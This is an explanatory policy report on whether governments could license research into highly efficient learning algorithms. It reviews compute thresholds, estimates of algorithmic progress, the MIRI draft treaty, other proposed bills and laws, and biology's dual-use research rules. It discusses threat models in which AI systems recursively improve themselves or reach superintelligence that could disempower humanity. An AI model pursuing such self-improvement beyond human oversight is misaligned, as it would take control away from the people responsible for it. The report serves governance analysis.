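# Licensing research into highly efficient general learning algorithms

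## Why license research instead of large training runs

A research licence for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a government permission that scientists must obtain before they work on certain learning algorithms. A learning algorithm is the procedure by which an AI system improves from data or experience, not the resulting model. The proposal responds to the worry that someone will find an algorithm efficient enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks, on a small number of chips. The main AI laws attach their strictest duties to very large training runs, so those duties would not apply to such work. Many who share this worry also expect artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially exceeds human ability, to follow soon after AGI.

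### Compute, algorithms and the thresholds in current law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

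Researchers use "effective compute" to mean the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a better algorithm needs a third of the operations, a developer with the same chips can train a model that would previously have required three times as many. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the yearly growth of effective compute from three factors: chips deliver about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on chips grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. If a government froze both chips and spending, effective compute would, by this estimate, still grow about 3 times a year.

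Current thresholds apply to compute alone. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent ASI for now, estimates in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that only about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

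Compute is practical to regulate because a developer can estimate the size of a run before it begins, and a frontier run takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Limiting capability directly would be better, but before a model is trained, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, gives this as the reason for using compute as a proxy. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require prior approval for those above 10^22, limits far lower than those in any law.

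### Licences, registration, bans and classification

A licence is permission that a person must get from an authority before starting an activity. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw it. Pure registration requires a person only to declare the activity and gives the authority no power to stop it, although some schemes called registration also require approval. A ban prohibits the activity, with no option to apply for a licence. Classification restricts who may know or share information, such as a research result, even if the work that produced it was lawful.

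The MIRI draft combines several of these. It bans the largest training runs, requires written approval from inspectors for medium ones, and requires states to keep a register of their larger chip clusters and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for controlling information. The act made data on nuclear weapons secret by default, including data that private citizens produce.

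Whether a regulator requires permission in advance or acts afterwards matters more for research than for training. An inspector who finds an unlawful training run can halt it before the model exists. But a research finding may fit on a few pages, and withdrawing the licence achieves very little once the discoverer has posted them online. Requiring permission in advance therefore appeals to people who fear the result, but it is difficult for the regulator, who has to judge a project before anyone knows what it will find.

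### Three ways research can defeat a compute limit

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They include such restrictions because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so progress can continue through one if only the other is limited. They expect this to happen in three ways.

Steady improvement in algorithms is the slowest way for compute requirements to fall. If a dangerous capability requires 10^24 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it will reach 10^22 FLOP after log(100)/log(3) years, or about 4.2. At sixfold a year, it will take about 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. The same chips would need two years for 10^24. At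 the threefold rate, about four years of progress would therefore shorten the job from two years to one week on a cluster about the size a well-funded university laboratory has.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that as algorithms became more efficient, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold for monitored clusters, and developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. It concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

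Progress can also come in jumps. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design that nearly all language models now use, in 2017. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, which is around two years of progress at once. Other estimates are higher, such as the 10 to 50 times at large scale in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A regulator can plan for a threefold improvement every year by revising the threshold on a schedule, but a jump may come without warning, and the regulator may learn of it only after others have put it to use.

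Another route is through methods other than deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks and is the basis of current AI. Scher and colleagues expect such methods to need far less computation, and their draft would allow restrictions on research into brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and older symbolic approaches if any of these seems likely to lead to ASI. They also observe that humans learn from much less data than current AI systems, which suggests that more data-efficient algorithms exist. This route is the most speculative of the three because it has no trend to extrapolate, and it is also the one against which a compute threshold offers the least protection.

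### How fast efficiency improves

The 4.2 years in the example depend entirely on the yearly rate, which researchers do not know well. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), as restated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Developers have since put much more effort into the later phases, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest.

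In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a common capability scale built from 38 tests. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of algorithms and data. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the factor is about 6. This figure is uncertain because they could estimate k only from three families of Meta's Llama models. The newest family alone gives a factor of 20, another gives 4, and the full range is 1 to 50.

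In the same month MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reported much faster rates. Its author selected the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given test score with the least compute so far, and fitted a line for each score. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author expects about 20-fold for the following year. These figures are meant to measure "catch-up" progress, the speed at which later developers can match an existing capability. This is the relevant quantity for a compute limit because it indicates how soon a small group could repeat what a large company did. One commenter thought the figures were reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach test scores but too high as a measure of catch-up progress.

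Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, which its author says might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 |
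| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 |

The first range is a 95% interval that Epoch AI reports from updated data, so it is wider than the original one. The second is a spread across model families, and the last two are 80% intervals based on personal judgement. A threshold would stay useful for six years or more at the low end of most of these ranges, and for about one year at the high end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured by estimates that happen to agree. It compares three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that they describe different things, with one describing the cost of running models rather than training them.

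Much of the measured gain may also have little to do with algorithms. The Epoch AI review attributes most of it to better training data, including data generated by larger models. Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs. In an early case, the small model kept 97% of the large one's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, compared the model designs and text collections of 2019 with later ones and found that data accounted for most of the progress. A licence for work on learning algorithms would not cover most data work unless its drafters included it. Distillation also requires someone to train the large model first, so a cap on large runs would prevent part of this progress.

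### Whether the gains reach small machines

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 came from. They trained small models, removed modern features one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same score. At small scale, the features they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding other published estimates still left the total below 100, while the 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times.

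They found an explanation when they varied the scale. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they required better performance. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

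If this is right, a researcher with one machine has gained far less from a decade of new algorithms than a company with a data centre has. A cap on training compute might then also slow algorithmic progress, which would weaken the case for a separate licence. But the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out the later phases of training. And the finding is much less reassuring about small clusters than about home computers, because the 3,360-fold gain appears at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about what sixteen H100s perform in nine or ten days.

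### The brain as evidence

The main argument that an algorithm could do far more with far less computation comes from the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. His estimates from the brain's known signalling mechanisms run from 10^13 to 10^17, and he thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 is needed. A person has lived for about 10^9 seconds by age 32, so at 10^15 FLOP per second, everything a brain computes on the way to adult competence comes to about 10^24 FLOP. Using the range of 10^13 to 10^17 instead gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 performs close to 10^15 operations per second, so sixteen of them could reach the low end of that range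 in about a week. The high end equals California's threshold.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues in his 2025 essays *Foom & Doom* that the cortex runs a general-purpose learning algorithm simple enough for a genome to specify, and that this algorithm explains how people master fields evolution never prepared them for. He thinks language models work differently and will not lead to ASI. Once researchers understand the brain's algorithm well enough to reproduce it, he expects human-level AI to run on a single gaming graphics card, with little further research needed to get from the first impressive results to ASI. If he is right, compute thresholds would give no warning, and a government could act only in the months before the discovery.

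Those who expect compute to remain decisive reply that the brain shows such an algorithm is possible, but not how hard it is to find. The 10^24 FLOP figure covers one lifetime and omits the evolution that produced the learner, which Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report put at roughly 10^41 FLOP. Finding good algorithms also seems to take compute. An Epoch AI article cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. It also asks why nobody has already found large gains at fixed compute if they are easy to find. The article still gives about a 15% chance that, once AI systems automate AI research, efficiency improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. That would reduce the compute needed for a 10^24 FLOP capability to 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about ten minutes.

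Past experience may be a poor guide to a world with a strict compute limit. AI companies have had growing supplies of chips and good reason to look for methods that exploit them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models progress that depends on scale and finds that capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. It adds that researchers under a lasting constraint might instead develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, an effective compute limit would push research towards algorithms that need little compute, which are the ones it is least able to control.

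## What existing proposals and laws would license or forbid

Few proposals would regulate the search for better learning algorithms itself. MIRI's draft treaty would do so directly, and an older idea for review boards would have done so through research funding. Most others would regulate training runs, models or finished systems, so they would apply to an efficient new algorithm only once somebody had built something with it. Existing laws differ too. The EU's AI Act exempts research that takes place before a product reaches the market, while China requires ethics committees to approve some AI projects before they begin.

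### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The most detailed text on research is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and they offer the wording as an illustration. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Under *Article VIII*, governments and this agency would control five categories of "Restricted Research":

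- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make AI more capable or more efficient;
- training methods that are distributed or decentralised, or optimised for consumer hardware;
- AI paradigms beyond machine learning;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, to include model architectures, training algorithms, ways of dividing work between chips, and the selection and generation of data. It excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so a researcher who found prompts that greatly improved an existing model's results would remain free to publish them.

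The category on consumer hardware is aimed most directly at AGI on a few chips. It has no capability condition, so it would also cover adapting a training method so that a small speech-recognition model can learn on a phone. The category on other paradigms is broader, because the treaty counts as AI any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Read literally, this includes hand-written planning software for a warehouse. A brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects could come under any of the first three headings, depending on whether officials regarded it as machine learning, and it would be hard to argue that it came under none of them.

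The agency's Research Controls division would class each Restricted Research activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and open it to the division for review, and they would have to prohibit and prevent Banned Research. The article gives no test for choosing between the two. It also does not require researchers to get permission before starting a Controlled project, so on paper it contains no licence. In practice, a division that could see every Controlled project and reclassify any of them would have most of the powers of a licensing authority.

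The draft's ordinary licence applies to training runs. To get approval for a medium-sized run, a government must submit all the training code and give agency staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend this period repeatedly. An official could examine a new algorithm before anyone used it at scale, but an inventor who never needed more than 10^22 FLOP would not have to apply.

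A further paragraph forbids governments to assist, encourage or share Banned Research, including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, providing controlled tools or chips, or facilitating collaboration. The paragraph binds states, so a government that paid for a university course on a banned method would clearly break it. It is less clear how a private blogger who explained the same method would be treated, which would depend on whether national law counted the explanation itself as Banned Research. The treaty also leaves penalties for individuals to national law, provided they are proportionate and strong enough to deter. States face much more serious consequences. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to develop ASI in violation of the research rules, other parties may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy its AI hardware.

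The Research Controls division may change the categories and the boundary between the two classes as conditions change, and researchers may ask it to do so. If delay would create a security risk, the agency's director-general can change the limits of restricted research immediately, for 30 days. After that, the change needs approval from a 15-member Executive Council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. No member has a veto. If the council has not reached consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, which would be six votes if only the quorum of ten were present and all voted.

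Changing the rules this quickly suits sudden jumps in efficiency, but a research team could start a lawful project on Monday and have to stop on Tuesday because of one official's decision.

### The narrower version of November 2025

Scher and colleagues would first restrict "certain machine learning-related research" and extend the restrictions to other paradigms only if those paradigms seemed likely to lead to ASI. They want the limits as narrow as possible and would explicitly protect application-specific work such as self-driving cars, though they accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. They also replace the 15-member council with one that starts with only the United States and China. Other states could join later, but keeping the number small would make the rules easier to change.

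Their report would also have inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved techniques, for example from a whitelist. New algorithms, normally allowed by default, would be off limits at that scale until someone approved them. But neither version requires approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the whitelist would stop people from scaling up a moderately efficient algorithm but do little about an extremely efficient one.

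The narrower version spares logicians, roboticists and cognitive scientists whose work shows no sign of leading to ASI. It also carries the risk, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, that the agreement would not be robust if another paradigm succeeded. Waiting until a paradigm looks promising works well if the promise becomes visible gradually and in public. If Byrnes is right that ASI would follow soon after the first impressive results, only the broader version would restrict the research early enough, but it would also restrict a great deal of harmless research for years beforehand.

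### Proposals that start from a compute cap

An earlier draft treaty, proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10^21, but it would not regulate algorithms. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or improves AI capabilities. This definition would be a reasonable first draft of what a research licence should cover, but none of the treaty's operative articles uses the term. States would respond to better algorithms by meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

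One rule in Miotti's proposal applies regardless of the amount of compute. States would have to prohibit the development of human-level AI and ASI, and report suspected violators to the UN Security Council. Trying to build AGI on a desktop computer would therefore be illegal, but a researcher who published a much more efficient algorithm without intending to build AGI would break no rule, even if others could build it by following the paper.

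Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes two limits on computation in *Chapter 8: How to not build AGI* (2025). He would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system may run at 10^20 FLOP per second. The first cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's training cap because he wants it to prevent runaway superintelligence and leaves AGI to licensing and liability law.

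The licences would come in tiers based on a system's capability, from a lowest tier where a developer would only have to notify the regulator to a highest tier where the developer would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before development began. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. In some cases executives could be personally and criminally liable.

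The licence tiers depend on capability, so they would in principle apply to an AGI trained on a few chips, but the liability rules might not. Aguirre would let developers escape strict liability by making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and one of the grounds he lists is that the system is small in terms of compute. This makes sense as long as small systems are weak, but an efficient enough algorithm would make a small system powerful. Aguirre does write that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems became more efficient as quickly as image recognition did in one study, where the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year.

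### Review boards for AGI research

Proposals to review AI projects in advance are older than compute thresholds. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed that expert boards examine AI research proposals much as medical boards do. A board would decide whether a project concerned ordinary AI for a limited domain or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to AGI could lose their funding or be partly or completely banned, except for safety work. Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed such boards again in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of ways to reduce the danger.

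The boards would examine the research itself, at any scale, which compute caps cannot do. Unlike proposals to license AI engineers, they would assess projects rather than people. Their weakness is that they would have to predict where a project will lead. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages. A board reviewing the proposal would very probably have classed it as limited-domain work and approved it. Boards that act through grants also have no power over companies and individuals who fund their own research.

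### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a national ban in the US Congress. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026 and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* later reported that they were still there. The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

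The Act would permanently ban ASI, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. The sponsors changed their definition of ASI before introducing the bill. An early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI. The definition in the press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds humans across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

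The authorisation requirement applies to models. Tom's Guide reports that companies would need government permission to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and further approval before deploying them. The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the new secretary would adjust each year. On these accounts, a scientist who works out a new learning algorithm on paper, or tests it on a small cluster, would not need authorisation. Lowering the threshold would cover smaller models, but not research that involves no model.

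A broader part of the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, according to Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Schlangen mentions no minimum amount of compute for this ban. If there is none, even a small prototype that could do AI research would be illegal, but a paper describing its algorithm would be legal because a paper is not a system. The bill would therefore restrict AI research by machines much more than AI research by people.

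The penalties could still make some researchers cautious. People who recklessly breach certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property connected with a violation. Someone testing a promising algorithm cannot be sure which abilities the resulting system will have, and a prosecutor might later call the test reckless.

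The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before their release, though it includes measures on national security risks, according to The Standard.

### How EU and Chinese law treat research

The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but this exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory in Paris could therefore discover and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm without having any obligations to the regulator under the Act. The Act's requirements are less clear for a company that builds a powerful system and keeps it for internal use.

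China has gone further towards requiring approval for research in advance. Its trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review took effect in December 2023. They require universities, institutes and companies that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up ethics committees, which must approve each covered project before it starts. For projects on a special list, a panel of outside experts must then review the committee's decision. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules for AI with a similar two-stage review.

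Three entries on the 2023 list concern AI:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or shape social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

None of them mentions general intelligence, training compute or efficiency. A team working on a brain-like learning algorithm would have no obvious reason to go before the outside experts unless it also planned one of these applications. The Chinese rules show that a large AI power can require approval for research at the project stage, but the committee that decides first usually belongs to the institution proposing the research.

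| Proposal or law | What triggers the rule | Who decides | What stays allowed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Article VIII*, book version | Research in five categories | International agency | Controlled Research, under monitoring | National penalties for individuals; sanctions or force against states |
| Scher and colleagues | Machine learning research that advances towards ASI or weakens verification | Council led by the US and China, with a technical body | Application-specific AI; other paradigms for now | Sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt ASI development |
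| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP, or AGI at any scale | Member states, later an agency | Research on algorithms; smaller systems | Left to member states |
| Aguirre | Compute caps; capability tiers | National regulators | Systems below the caps that meet the standards for their tier | Strict liability, sometimes criminal |
| Yampolskiy's review boards | Projects that might lead to AGI | Expert panels | Limited-domain AI; safety research | Loss of funding, or a ban |
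| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 operations, or a precursor trait | New federal department | Research that produces no covered system | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the market | European Commission | Research before that point | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's ethics review | Ethically sensitive projects | Ethics committee, plus outside experts for listed projects | Approved projects | Administrative sanctions |

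### The case against, and the replies

In his November 2026 article, Schlangen objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would punish systems for what they could do, even if they had done no harm. Under the bill, a precursor characteristic is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill never defines recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Its sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies have already developed. He also objects that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

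The sponsors seem to intend the bill to affect current systems. Casar says in the release printed by the Orlando Advocate that it would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, and he gives AI that develops new AI in place of humans as an example. The department would also supervise the removal of such capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a model and keep it. This answers the complaint that the bill goes too far better than the complaint that it is vague. A company can at least test a finished model for a listed trait, but scientists have no comparable test for an idea, so a research licence written in the same "could lead to" language would leave them unsure what it covered.

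Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a more general case against licensing in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, because its users can put it to any purpose, as they can a computer, so a regulator who insists on safety will end up restricting access to the model itself. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, he warned, the few companies and officials with access will hold enormous power over everyone else. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open, so that more people can study the technology and defend themselves against its misuse.

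Howard was writing about models, but much of his argument also applies to research. A learning algorithm has even more possible uses than a trained model. A licensing authority would probably also find it easier to approve a large company with a compliance department than a graduate student.

Scher and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that a government could abuse the powers to track researchers and monitor training, and they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build ASI with little public oversight and leave it in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Unlike licensing, their agreement would permit nobody to build ASI, so it would not create a privileged group of licence holders with access to it. Aguirre's tiered licences are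 more exposed to Howard's objection, since only developers who could afford to meet the highest standards would be allowed to build the most capable systems.

Howard's alternative, regulating use, assumes that society can respond after a harmful use. Scher and colleagues deny this for ASI. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping well before the danger point, since governments already take strict precautions against nuclear risks that are hundreds of times less likely. A reader who thinks extinction is far less likely than that, or who expects dangerous systems to give clear warning, has much less reason to accept controls on research.

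Opponents also warn that restrictions would make the United States less competitive. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to address this concern by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Scher and colleagues agree that acting alone would achieve little, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused by itself.

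## How biology has defined dangerous research

US officials have tried for more than twenty years to define dangerous biological research in terms that a scientist can apply before starting an experiment. They are concerned with dual-use research, which scientists do for legitimate purposes but whose results others could use to cause serious harm. A definition can list materials, such as particular viruses, or outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily. It can also rely on experts to judge what results a project is reasonably likely to have. Most US policies have combined these methods, and they classify some well-known cases differently.

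### The seven experiments of the Fink report

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus deadlier. They had altered it to try to create a contraceptive for controlling mice, which damage crops. The altered virus killed mice of a type that normally survives mousepox, including some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and biosecurity specialists worried that someone could make smallpox deadlier in the same way.

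A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, discussed the case in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). People usually call it the Fink report, after the committee's chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee recommended expert review of seven kinds of experiment, namely those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
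- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list consists of outcomes rather than organisms. The mousepox result fits two of them, because the virus became more virulent and overcame vaccination. But a reviewer of the original proposal would have seen a plan for a contraceptive. Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, two other Australian scientists, argued later in 2001 that earlier publications had made the result predictable. If they were right, a well-informed board could have recognized the danger in advance, although the researchers who knew the project best had not expected the result.

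### Fifteen agents and seven effects

In 2012 the government adopted the idea of listing outcomes but applied it only to research on listed materials. Its policy on "dual use research of concern" covered 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola virus and the smallpox viruses. An agency first asked whether a project used one of the 15. If not, the review ended. If so, the agency asked whether the work would have one of seven effects, and finally whether it was reasonable to anticipate that someone would directly misuse the results to cause widespread harm. A companion policy in 2014 had universities go through similar steps.

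The seven effects closely resembled those on the Fink committee's list. The drafters dropped weaponisation as a separate item and added two effects: making a host population more susceptible and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The agent list was useful because anyone could apply it. A laboratory manager could check 15 names in a minute, and an auditor would get the same answer. But the list excluded every other agent, including mousepox, so a US laboratory could have repeated the Australian project without any review under the policy. The list still had the same 15 entries when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the virus that causes COVID-19 was never added.

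In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta in Canada, working with a US company that wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, published a paper describing how it had recreated the horsepox virus, which scientists believe to be extinct in nature. Horsepox is not considered a serious danger to people, but critics objected that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox, a close relative that survives only in two official collections. The 2012 policy covered the recreation of extinct agents only if they were on its list, and horsepox was not. The danger lay in what the work taught, which a list of materials could not cover. The policy would not have applied to the team even if horsepox had been listed, because the work was done outside the United States with private money.

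### Judging what a project is likely to produce

In 2017, at the end of a funding pause that had begun in 2014, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework that defined the pathogens it covered by their properties rather than by a list. It applied to pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or virulent, and that were likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent and to spread uncontrollably among people. The department would review a project before funding it if the funding agency could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use such a pathogen. Vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses were exempt.

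This definition could apply to an undiscovered virus, but it would still have missed mousepox, which does not infect people, and probably horsepox too. It also left a lot to the judgement of whoever read the proposal first. By 2023 the department had reviewed only three or four projects. That January, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated" and recommended that it write one. Without a common standard, it is hard to tell whether the department reviewed so few projects because few were dangerous or because funding agencies rarely referred the dangerous ones.

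One such judgement, about coronavirus research, was disputed. In 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit with a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reported that its Chinese collaborators had already built hybrid SARS-like viruses, and proposed infection experiments with them. According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which obtained internal emails, NIH managers sent the proposal to a committee that decided what counted as "gain-of-function" research, and the committee let the experiments proceed. Under the funding pause, the term meant work that made certain viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*.

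In 2021 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus. He said the researchers had neither expected nor intended this result. He also said the project had not met the 2017 definition because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. As with mousepox, officials classified the work based on a prediction made at the proposal stage, which turned out to be wrong.

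The White House tried to repair both methods in a policy of May 2024. One category combined a much longer list of agents with nine outcomes. The other covered any research that could be expected to give a pathogen pandemic potential, and set a lower bar for severity than the 2017 framework. The policy defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it technically possible but highly unlikely. Critics complained that the policy had no independent agency to review proposals (Zimmer and Anthes, New York Times, 2025).

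NIH, the largest federal funder of medical research, had planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, according to *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM. President Trump signed an order to replace the policy on 5 May, so nobody found out how well it would have worked at NIH.

### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis grants

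Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could have significant societal consequences and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that these resemble the outcomes in earlier dual-use policies. They are nearly the same seven as in 2012. The main change is that the order has no list of agents, so the outcomes apply to any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease.

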